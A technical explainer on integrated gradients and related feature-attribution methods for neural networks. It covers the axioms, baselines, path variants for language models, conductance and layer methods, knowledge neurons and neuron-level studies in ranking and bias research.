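Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms, which are properties that they thought any attribution method should have. They had first looked for an experiment that could rank methods, but every one they considered mixed up three possible causes of a strange result. The altered inputs might be unnatural, the model might be behaving badly, or the attribution method might be at fault. Apart from completeness, their main axioms are:

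| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |
| Linearity | The scores for a·F + b·G are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. |
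| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes F, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |

The function that levels off at 1 shows that gradient × input violates sensitivity. IG satisfies it because, when only one feature differs from its baseline value, every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores 0, so the whole change in output is attributed to the feature that differs. Implementation invariance holds because IG uses only the slopes of F, which depend on the function and not on how the network computes it. Linearity holds because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the same is true of integrals.

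People can accept these axioms and still disagree about what a fair division is. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives the full score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all the way along the line. The Shapley values again divide the output equally, ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The same behaviour of IG explains why it sometimes gave no credit to a strong TAL1 pattern in the DNA experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues.

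Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example of a product for which they find IG more equitable than the Shapley values. The function is x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with both features at 2 and a baseline of zero, so the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley values divide this equally between the two features, while IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, in proportion to how many times each enters the product.

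### Why LRP and DeepLIFT can break implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate implementation invariance with two small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are then 0, so A and B are the same function. At the input (3, 1) both equal 1. With baseline (0, 0), the methods give:

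| Method | Scores for A | Scores for B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constants receive no share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constants receive a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

DeepLIFT gives A and B different attributions because the constant −1 is in a different place in each. In A, it is inside the outer ReLU. The input to that ReLU rises by 2 from its baseline value while its output rises by 1, so the Rescale rule halves the contributions of both features. In B, the constant is in the neuron that takes x₁ as input, so it affects only the contribution of x₁.

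Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of finite differences. The formula they use to show this has a single intermediate quantity, and in that case the ratios do multiply correctly, because the intermediate difference cancels. The rule can fail when several features feed into one nonlinear function, as in A and B.

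The objection also depends on the version of LRP. If constants receive their share of relevance, epsilon-LRP equals gradient × input on any ReLU network, and gradient × input depends only on the function the network computes. This version of LRP therefore gives both networks the same scores, (3, −1), though they add up to 2 instead of 1.

How much the axiom matters depends on the question. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can produce different parameters for the same function, and they see no reason for the explanations to differ. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input. Someone studying how a particular network computes its output may want scores that reflect its internal structure, which conductance and other methods for hidden neurons are meant to provide.

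### Questions and translations

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to two text models. One was a convolutional network that read a question about a table and predicted the type of answer, such as a number, a date or yes/no. The baseline replaced every embedding with a zero vector. High scores mostly fell on phrases that a person writing rules by hand would choose, such as "how many" for a number. The scores suggested another rule, that "total number" calls for a numeric answer. In one question about two basketball players, "charles" had a high score for the yes/no prediction.

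The other model was an LSTM-based translation system. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the probability of each word piece in the German output to the word pieces in the English input. For the baseline, they set all input embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. In "good morning ladies and gentlemen", the score for "und" went mostly to "and", and the score for "Morgen" mostly to "morning". This model was so nonlinear that the sums needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

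Sundararajan and colleagues say the translation results make intuitive sense, but this is weak support, because a method that simply matched words by meaning would also give sensible results, whatever the model was doing. The "charles" result is more informative because nobody would have guessed it, and anyone with the model could test it by changing the name.

A chemistry example from the same paper did lead to a check. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, IG gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information from atoms with that from atom pairs. The scores had therefore exposed a real property of the network, in which all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically.

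### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

The 2017 paper argued in two steps that IG was unique. It first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. A path method integrates slopes along a straight or curved path from the baseline to the input. The paper then claimed that, among path methods, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry. Both claims turned out to need extra assumptions.

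The claim about path methods relied on a theorem by Friedman (2004) about dividing a project's cost among its users. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, higher demand never lowers the total cost in that setting, and nobody's share can be negative. A neural network's output can fall when a feature's value increases, so attribution methods have to allow negative scores. The axioms then also allow paths that double back.

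For example, take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Suppose a path goes around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ doesn't change while x₁ increases, because x₂ is then 0, and it falls by 1 while x₁ decreases, because x₂ is then 1. The final scores are (−1, 2), which add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the other axioms also hold. Yet x₁ gets a negative score even though increasing it never lowers the output on the square.

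Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If F never falls as the features move from their baseline values to their input values, no feature may get a negative score. With this axiom, the only methods left are those that use a path on which no feature reverses direction, or an average over several such paths. Shapley values are among them, since each order of arrival is a path that moves one feature at a time.

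The symmetry claim failed for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas (2021) observed that a method can therefore satisfy it by taking the straight line in those cases and some other path in all the rest.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A change of units can map any two different baseline and input values to 0 and 1, so the path must have the same shape for every input. If symmetry is also required, the straight line is the only single path on which no feature reverses direction.

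Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is unique under other sets of axioms. One set replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The worked network depends only on this sum. At the input (3, 1) its output is still 1, and IG gives (0.75, 0.25), while the Shapley values stay at (0.5, 0.5). They admit that proportionality makes more sense for dividing costs among investors than for explaining models, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

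So the uniqueness results hold, but each includes an axiom that people can reasonably reject. They also take the baseline as given.

### The baseline is part of the question

On the worked network, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores at (1, 1) from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0). The path now starts where x₁ + x₂ = 1 and stays on the flat part of the function, so every slope after the starting point is 0. These zeros are correct, but they describe a different comparison. The scores from baseline (0, 0) explain why the output is higher than it would be without either token, whereas the scores from baseline (1, 0) show that adding the second token changes nothing when the first is already there.

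A baseline that differs from the prompt in only one word can be useful. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a user could choose "The key to the cabinet" as the baseline and explain the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". Only "keys" differs from its baseline embedding, so it gets the entire score and the other four words get 0. This isolates the effect of the plural but doesn't show what the four shared words contribute.

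Image models have the same problem. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black image as the baseline, every black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it scores 0 even in a picture of a blackbird. One remedy, from a TensorFlow tutorial, is to average the scores for a black and a white baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could very slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions computed from that baseline might reflect peculiarities of the picture. For text they chose the zero vector, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents no importance. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input to a text model.

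Sarpong and Commey mention other possible baselines, including a sample from the training data and, for a sentence, a paraphrase. They ask researchers to report which baseline they used.

### Averaging over many baselines

A user who has no reason to prefer one baseline can draw many and average the IG scores. Erion and colleagues (2021) suggested this under the name expected gradients, with examples from the training data as baselines, because a plain black or white image is unlike anything the model has learned from. In the general form that Lundstrom and colleagues analyse, with baselines x′ drawn from a distribution D,

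score of i = average over x′ from D of IGᵢ(x, x′)

The scores then add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. If D contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) with equal probability, each token in the worked network gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. The total is 0.5, which equals 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.5.

Running a full IG calculation for every baseline would be expensive, so programs estimate both averages together:

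1. Draw a baseline x′ at random.
2. Draw a fraction α between 0 and 1 at random.
3. Compute the slopes at x′ + α(x − x′) and multiply each by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

Each draw takes one forward and one backward pass. GradientSHAP, which Captum offers, follows the same procedure but adds a little random noise to the input. The name refers to Shapley values, but the procedure moves all features together along a straight line instead of one at a time. For the minimum function at input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero and no noise, GradientSHAP gives (1, 0), as IG does.

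With sampling, completeness holds only approximately, and a gap may simply be due to too few samples. The average can also hide large differences between baselines, as with the 0.5 and 0 above.

### Why text is harder than images

Although a half-darkened photograph still looks like a photograph, the vector halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "superb" generally matches no word, and a language model has not been trained on such vectors. Standard IG also moves every token at once, so at α = 0.5 the model receives a whole sequence of half-strength embeddings. The gradients there may have little to do with how the model handles real sentences, but IG gives them the same weight in the average as any others.

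Replacing the zero vector with the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short sequences, doesn't necessarily help. Models commonly ignore padding during training, so they may have learned nothing useful about what it means in the middle of a sentence.

Sanyal and Ren (2021) proposed a path that stays closer to real words in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. For each word, the method builds the path backward from the word to the baseline:

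1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Choose one neighbour as the next stop. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3, and another picks the one with the most entries that need no adjustment.
3. Adjust any entry of that neighbour's embedding that does not lie between the current word's value and the baseline's value, so that no entry ever turns back.
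4. Repeat from the chosen neighbour until there are enough points.
5. Reverse the order. At each point, multiply the slopes by the distance to the next point, and add up the products.

The slopes now come from points near real embeddings. But each word follows its own chain of neighbours, so the words at a given step may not form a sensible sentence. The points may also be unevenly spaced, which can make the sum less accurate, so the completeness check is still needed.

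Enguehard (2023) left the straight line alone in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* and changed what moves along it:

1. Replace one token with the mask token and keep all the others as they are.
2. Integrate the slopes for that token along the straight line from the mask embedding to its real embedding.
3. Repeat for every token.

Masked language models are trained to fill in words hidden by a mask token, so a mask-token baseline is already part of their training input. Only one position at a time holds an unfamiliar vector, and the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning.

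With this repair, only one token moves on each path, so by the completeness proof the scores of its embedding entries add up to F(x) minus the output with that token masked. Single-token ablation gives the same total when the mask token is its baseline, so the repaired method loses the advantage that IG had over ablation. On the worked network, with 0 as the mask, both methods give (0, 0). For 1,000 tokens and 50 steps, the repaired method takes 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes, while ablation gets the same total for each token from 1,001 forward passes. The extra computation is useful only to someone who needs the scores of individual embedding entries.

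### Evidence from recent language models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the IG path in LLaMA-3.2, a transformer from Meta, while testing their own method, which uses the length of a gradient at the real input. In one example, the model predicted that a person was "liberal", and their method pointed to the word "Columbia". IG with a zero baseline gave much higher scores to the first few tokens.

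Liu and colleagues then plotted the gradients at individual points on the path. Near α = 0.01, where the embeddings were almost zero, the gradients were large and fell off roughly exponentially with position in the text. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern resembled that of their own method only near the real input. The large gradients near the baseline therefore dominated the average.

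They also compared IG with gradient × input on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA a model has to predict the last word of a story passage, and in IWSLT2017 it completes an English translation of a German text. Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. More negative numbers mean that a method had found more important tokens. They ran the test once with zero vectors in place of the removed tokens and once with padding tokens. These are the results for the larger model from each family:

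| Model and task | IG, zero vectors | Gradient × input, zero vectors | IG, padding | Gradient × input, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.70 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.80 | −1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.80 | −1.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
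| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −0.42 | −0.43 |

On LLaMA, IG was clearly worse however the tokens were removed. On Qwen, the two methods were practically tied, so the averaging added computation without any benefit. On Gemma with zero vectors, IG did better on translation and worse on LAMBADA, but both differences disappeared with padding.

This is weaker evidence against IG in general for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues used only 20 steps, so part of the loss may be numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues gave 20 as the bottom of their suggested range, and their own translation model needed 100 or more. Second, Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its vector of IG values instead of the sum. Positive and negative entries that would cancel in a sum all add to the length, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness. A signed sum with more steps might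 favour the early tokens less. However, the strong gradients near the zero baseline are a property of the model, and more steps would only measure them more accurately.

Researchers are still looking for better paths. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the difference between an image and its baseline into components by singular value decomposition and add the largest components first, so broad shapes appear on the path before fine texture. They report less noisy maps on image classifiers, but caution that a path that is optimal by their criterion may not give faithful scores. Their main evaluation covers only images, where large components tend to correspond to visible structure, and there is no guarantee that large components of embeddings are similarly meaningful.

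Another approach is to train the model so that a suitable baseline exists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. The mask embedding therefore comes to represent "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline when they attribute an output to input tokens. Unlike the models that Liu and colleagues tested, Steerling-8B was trained on some inputs in which nearly every token is missing.

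This solves the problem at the baseline, but the straight line from the mask embedding to a word's embedding still passes through vectors that are neither. In masked training text, each position holds either a word or a mask. Ablation and Shapley values switch tokens between the two, so the inputs they use keep this form, but IG uses inputs that don't at every step between the two ends of the line.

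## From 2018: scoring hidden layers and single neurons

Token scores apply to one input at a time. A word that determines how the model classifies one review may be missing from the next, and if it recurs, it is usually in another position. A hidden neuron has a fixed place in the network, so researchers can average its scores over thousands of inputs and learn which neurons the network relies on for a whole class of outputs.

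The simplest way to score a neuron is to treat its layer as the input and reuse gradient × input. If y is the neuron's activation,

gradient × activation = y · ∂F/∂y

This is also a first-order estimate with an implicit baseline of zero, and it has the same problem with saturation. In 2018 two groups replaced the single slope with an average of slopes over many inputs.

### Internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut a network f in two at a chosen layer. The first part, h, computes the layer's activations z from the input, and the second part, g, computes the target from those activations, so f(x) = g(h(x)). They defined the influence of neuron j as its average slope over a distribution P of inputs:

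influence of j = average over x from P of ∂g/∂zⱼ, taken at z = h(x)

If P contains a single input, the influence is the ordinary gradient. If P contains all pictures of pelicans, it measures what the network relies on for pelicans in general. P can also be the points on the straight line from a baseline to an input, which gives

internal influence of y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα

with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′). Later papers mostly use the name for this version.

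Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier, at a layer with 4,096 neurons. For each of five randomly chosen classes, they averaged the influences over pictures of that class, kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative values, and set the rest to zero. They then measured recall, the share of the class's pictures that the reduced network still classified correctly. For comparison, they chose neurons by average activation.

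| Class | Full network | Neurons chosen by influence | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of these classifiers produced false alarms. When neurons were chosen by influence, the best classifiers kept less than a quarter of them, and as few as 1% could match the full network. When they were chosen by activation, matching it took at least half. A neuron can be very active without affecting the prediction. Leino and colleagues searched for the number of neurons that gave the best recall, so the table shows the best case for both methods, but the gap between them is large.

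### Conductance

Internal influence averages the slope of the output with respect to a neuron but ignores how far the neuron's activation moved. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one hidden unit, y = −x, and the output F = y. As x goes from 0 to 1, y and F both fall from 0 to −1. The internal influence of y is +1, which is the correct slope because raising y would raise F. But y fell, so its contribution should be negative.

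Dhamdhere and colleagues derived a measure from integrated gradients instead. The conductance of neuron y for input feature i is

Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

with both slopes taken at the same point on the line from baseline to input. It is the part of feature i's IG score that flows through y. Adding up over all features gives the neuron's total conductance, which for the example above is −1, as it should be.

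On the worked network at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the calculation for the first token is:

1. The slope of F with respect to h₁ is 1, and the slope of h₁ with respect to the token is 1 along the whole line. The conductance through h₁ is 1 × 1 = 1.
2. The slope of F with respect to h₂ is −1. The slope of h₂ with respect to the token is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second half, so its average is ½. The conductance through h₂ is −½.

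The second token gives the same numbers:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second token | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The sums on the right are the tokens' IG scores, and the sums at the bottom are the neurons' total conductances. Each token adds 1 to h₁ but scores only 0.5, because h₂ cancels half of what the token contributes through h₁.

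The total of 1 follows from the chain rule:

1. Let y₁, y₂, … be the neurons of one layer. At every point on the line, ∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ).
2. Integrating both sides and multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives IGᵢ = Σⱼ Condᵢ(yⱼ). Each token's IG score is therefore the sum of its conductances through the layer.
3. Adding up over all features gives Σⱼ Cond(yⱼ) = Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

Step 1 holds only if every route from the input to the output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the neurons of one MLP block do not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past them, so their conductances add up only to the part of the change that went through that block. The entries of the residual stream at one depth, taken over all positions, do account for the whole change. Scores from different depths should not be added, since a route that passes through neurons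 in two blocks would count twice.

On the worked network, gradient × activation also gives (2, −1), because F is a linear function of h₁ and h₂. When something nonlinear follows the layer, gradient × activation can fail in the same ways as gradient × input, by giving 0 to a neuron whose effect has levelled off or too high a score to one just above a threshold. Conductance avoids both problems by averaging over the whole line, as IG does.

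### A cheaper way to compute total conductance

The formula for conductance contains the slope of every neuron with respect to every input feature. Computing these slopes directly takes a separate backward pass from each neuron at each step, so a layer of 3,000 neurons with 50 steps needs 150,000 backward passes. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that their implementation scaled poorly, which limited one experiment to 100 images.

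Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found that total conductance does not need these slopes. As α increases, each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the neuron then moves at the speed

dy/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side already appears in the formula for total conductance, so

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

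This is a path integral over the layer's own activations. As the input moves in a straight line, the activations trace out some path, usually a curved one, and each neuron gets its slope times its movement along that path. A program only has to record the activations at each step and take differences:

Cond(y) ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k − 1)

One backward pass per step gives ∂F/∂y for the entire layer, so 50 steps take 50 backward passes regardless of how many neurons the layer has. With four steps on the worked network, h₁ rises by 0.5 each time, and h₂ rises by 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these rises by the slopes 1 and −1 and adding up the results for each neuron gives 2 and −1 again. The shortcut gives only the bottom row of the table, because splitting a neuron's conductance among the tokens still requires that neuron's slopes with respect to the input.

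Shrikumar and colleagues then compared total conductance with DeepLIFT on a handwritten-digit classifier. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They measured each method's error as the average difference between these neurons' summed scores and the actual change in output.

| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Running time |
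|---|---|---|---|
| Total conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Total conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Averaging over the path gave no advantage over a single gradient here. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because the single gradient fails under saturation. They also note that better batching would make conductance faster to compute. Only RevealCancel, which the method applied to the fully connected layers, made a clear difference.

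### Layer integrated gradients

Another option is to apply IG directly to the layer. If G is the part of the network after the layer, and y and y′ are the layer's activations at the input and at the baseline, then

layer IG of neuron j = (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂yⱼ (y′ + α(y − y′)) dα

Layer IG thus follows a straight line between the two sets of activations, while conductance follows the path the activations take when the input moves in a straight line. The scores agree if that path is also straight or if the rest of the network is linear, but they can differ otherwise.

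In the worked network, h₂ stays at 0 until h₁ reaches 1. The activations (h₁, h₂) therefore go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turn toward (2, 1). Because F = h₁ − h₂ is linear, both methods still give (2, −1). Suppose the output were h₁ × h₂ instead, which equals 2 at the input:

| Method | Path of (h₁, h₂) | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer IG | (0, 0) → (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Conductance | (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

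With conductance, h₁ gets no credit for its rise from 0 to 1, because h₂ is 0 then and the product does not change. Layer IG gives h₁ credit for that rise because both neurons rise together on the straight line. Halfway along that line the activations are (1, 0.5), which no input to this network can produce. Conductance uses only activations that some input produces, but in a language model those inputs are the half-strength embeddings that cause problems for ordinary IG.

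### Explaining a neuron instead of the output

All the methods above explain the model's output. In neuron attribution the target is the neuron's activation instead, and IG gives

neuron IG of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

For h₂ in the worked network, this gives each token a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the activation of h₂. They do not depend on how the rest of the network uses h₂, so they would be the same if h₂ raised the output.

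Captum arranges its methods by these levels. The main ones for text are:

| Method | Primary | Layer | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Saliency | – | Neuron Gradient |
| Gradient × value | Input X Gradient | Layer Gradient X Activation | – |
| Averaged gradient | – | Internal Influence | – |
| Integrated gradients | Integrated Gradients | Layer Integrated Gradients | Neuron Integrated Gradients |
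| Conductance | – | Layer Conductance | Neuron Conductance |
| DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT | Layer DeepLIFT | Neuron DeepLIFT |
| Ablation | Feature Ablation | Layer Feature Ablation | Neuron Feature Ablation |

The names are easy to confuse. Shrikumar and colleagues called their fast version of total conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients". In Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, the same name refers to IG with the neuron's activation as the target. Captum's *Layer Attribution* cites Shrikumar and colleagues under Layer Conductance. Neuron Conductance adds to the confusion, because it scores tokens for one neuron but explains the model's output. For h₂ the results are:

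| Name | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients (Captum) | Each token's contribution to the activation of h₂ | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Neuron Conductance (Captum) | Each token's contribution to F through h₂ | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Layer Conductance (Captum), or Neuron Integrated Gradients (Shrikumar and colleagues) | Contribution of h₂ to F | −1 |

Someone who mixed up the first two would get the sign wrong.

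### Does conductance find the neurons that matter?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier and on a sentiment classifier for reviews. They scored each filter, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the input, by adding up its neurons' conductances. The sentiment network had 256 filters, each covering three to six words at a time.

In the first experiment, they switched off one filter at a time and measured how far the output fell. They then correlated the scores with the measured changes for 100 images and 100 sentences. For the images, they used only the highest-scoring filters.

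| Method | Correlation, images | Correlation, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Internal influence had a negative correlation on the sentiment task. Dhamdhere and colleagues traced this to the word embeddings, whose entries were mostly negative. Unlike conductance, internal influence does not multiply by these entries, so many of its scores had the wrong sign.

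Gradient × activation gave the best results, but Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact of the test. The method estimates how the output changes when one neuron is set to zero and the others stay as they are, and the experiment measured almost exactly that. Conductance instead divides up the change in output from a baseline at which all the filters have different values. The objection is fair if the aim is to divide up the whole output. For predicting the effect of removing one filter, though, gradient × activation did better on both networks and takes less compute.

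In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters cumulatively, starting with the highest conductance. On average, removing 3.7 of the image network's 5,484 filters was enough to change the prediction, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10. When they instead removed the 10 filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 images. They give no such figure for gradient × activation, so we can't use this test to compare that method with conductance.

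The feature selection experiment does compare all four methods. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five image classes, picked the filters with the highest average scores for those classes, and trained a linear classifier on these filters alone. The average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
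| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance did best, especially with few filters. The classifiers had only about 20 test images per class, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The test also measures how well a filter distinguishes classes, which is related to but not the same as its contribution to the original network's output.

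Conductance scores over about 4,000 sentences showed that nearly every filter in the sentiment network contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. To look for negation, Dhamdhere and colleagues ran "this is not good" through the network and found three filters with high conductance for the words "not good". Many of the other sentences in which these filters had high conductance contained negations, such as "if not memorable", but some only toned a statement down and a few had no clear connection to negation. The filters with high conductance for "not bad" were more consistent.

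### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the same approach to facts. They gave BERT, a masked language model, sentences with the answer to a factual question masked. The target P was the probability of the correct answer. They scored the neurons of the MLP blocks at the masked position by scaling one neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value w̄:

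score of neuron w = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂w (αw̄) dα

Only one neuron moves in this formula, so, as with sequential integrated gradients, the score equals the effect of ablation:

P(with w = w̄) − P(with w = 0)

One extra forward pass per neuron would give the same number. Layer IG instead scales all the neurons in the layer together, which needs far fewer passes but gives different scores whenever the neurons interact.

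Neurons with scores above a threshold formed a coarse set. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), Dai and colleagues assumed that different prompts for the same fact would use the same knowledge neurons, so they refined the set by keeping only neurons that a certain percentage of the prompts shared.

This step should remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. It would not remove a neuron that raises the probability of every capital city, since it would help with "Dublin" in every sentence about the capital of Ireland. The step could also keep a neuron that merely makes nouns more likely than verbs. A high score shows that the neuron made the correct answer more probable. To show that it stores the fact, researchers would also have to check that changing the neuron leaves other facts and the sentence's grammar largely intact.

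### Neurons in a ranking model

In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied Shrikumar and colleagues' fast form of total conductance to MonoBERT. This search model reads a query and a passage together and classifies the passage as relevant or non-relevant. Vast and colleagues scored the outputs of the linear transformations in the attention and MLP blocks and summed each output's score over all tokens.

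To choose a baseline, they measured the average difference between the probabilities of the two labels on 1,000 examples. The difference was 1 for the original inputs. Replacing all embeddings with zero vectors reduced it to 0.67, and replacing all tokens with padding reduced it to 0.21. Replacing only the query had no effect. They therefore used padding for the whole input. A zero-vector baseline made their main effects weaker but did not change their conclusions.

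Vast and colleagues computed average scores on eight datasets, including MS MARCO, which the model was trained on. The top neurons for "relevant" and for "non-relevant" hardly overlapped. The way they defined the targets may partly explain this, because a neuron that always pushes toward one label has a positive score for that label and a negative score for the other.

To test the scores, they set selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model ranked passages. The table gives the percentage loss in ranking quality among the top ten results, so negative numbers are improvements. The first column of each pair averages results over five datasets from other domains (LoTTE).

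| Neurons set to zero | Top 0.1%, LoTTE | Top 0.1%, MS MARCO | Top 1%, LoTTE | Top 1%, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-relevant" on MS MARCO | 35.6 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| "Relevant" on MS MARCO | 3.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| "Non-relevant" on all datasets | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| "Relevant" on all datasets | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

The "non-relevant" neurons from MS MARCO clearly matter, since removing a thousandth of the neurons reduced ranking quality by more than a third. There is much weaker evidence that the model uses a core set of neurons for relevance in every domain, since removing the "relevant" neurons common to all datasets had almost no effect. This may be partly because those sets are smaller, as they contain only neurons that were in the top group for every dataset.

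### Bias and the choice of layer

In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored neurons to reduce social bias in language models. An earlier method for BERT, integrated gap gradients (IG²), scored neurons in the MLP blocks by their contribution to the difference between the probabilities of two demographic groups. Lin and colleagues write that this may work less well in larger models because later layers transform the influence of single neurons in lower layers and may suppress it, so those neurons tend to contribute little to the output.

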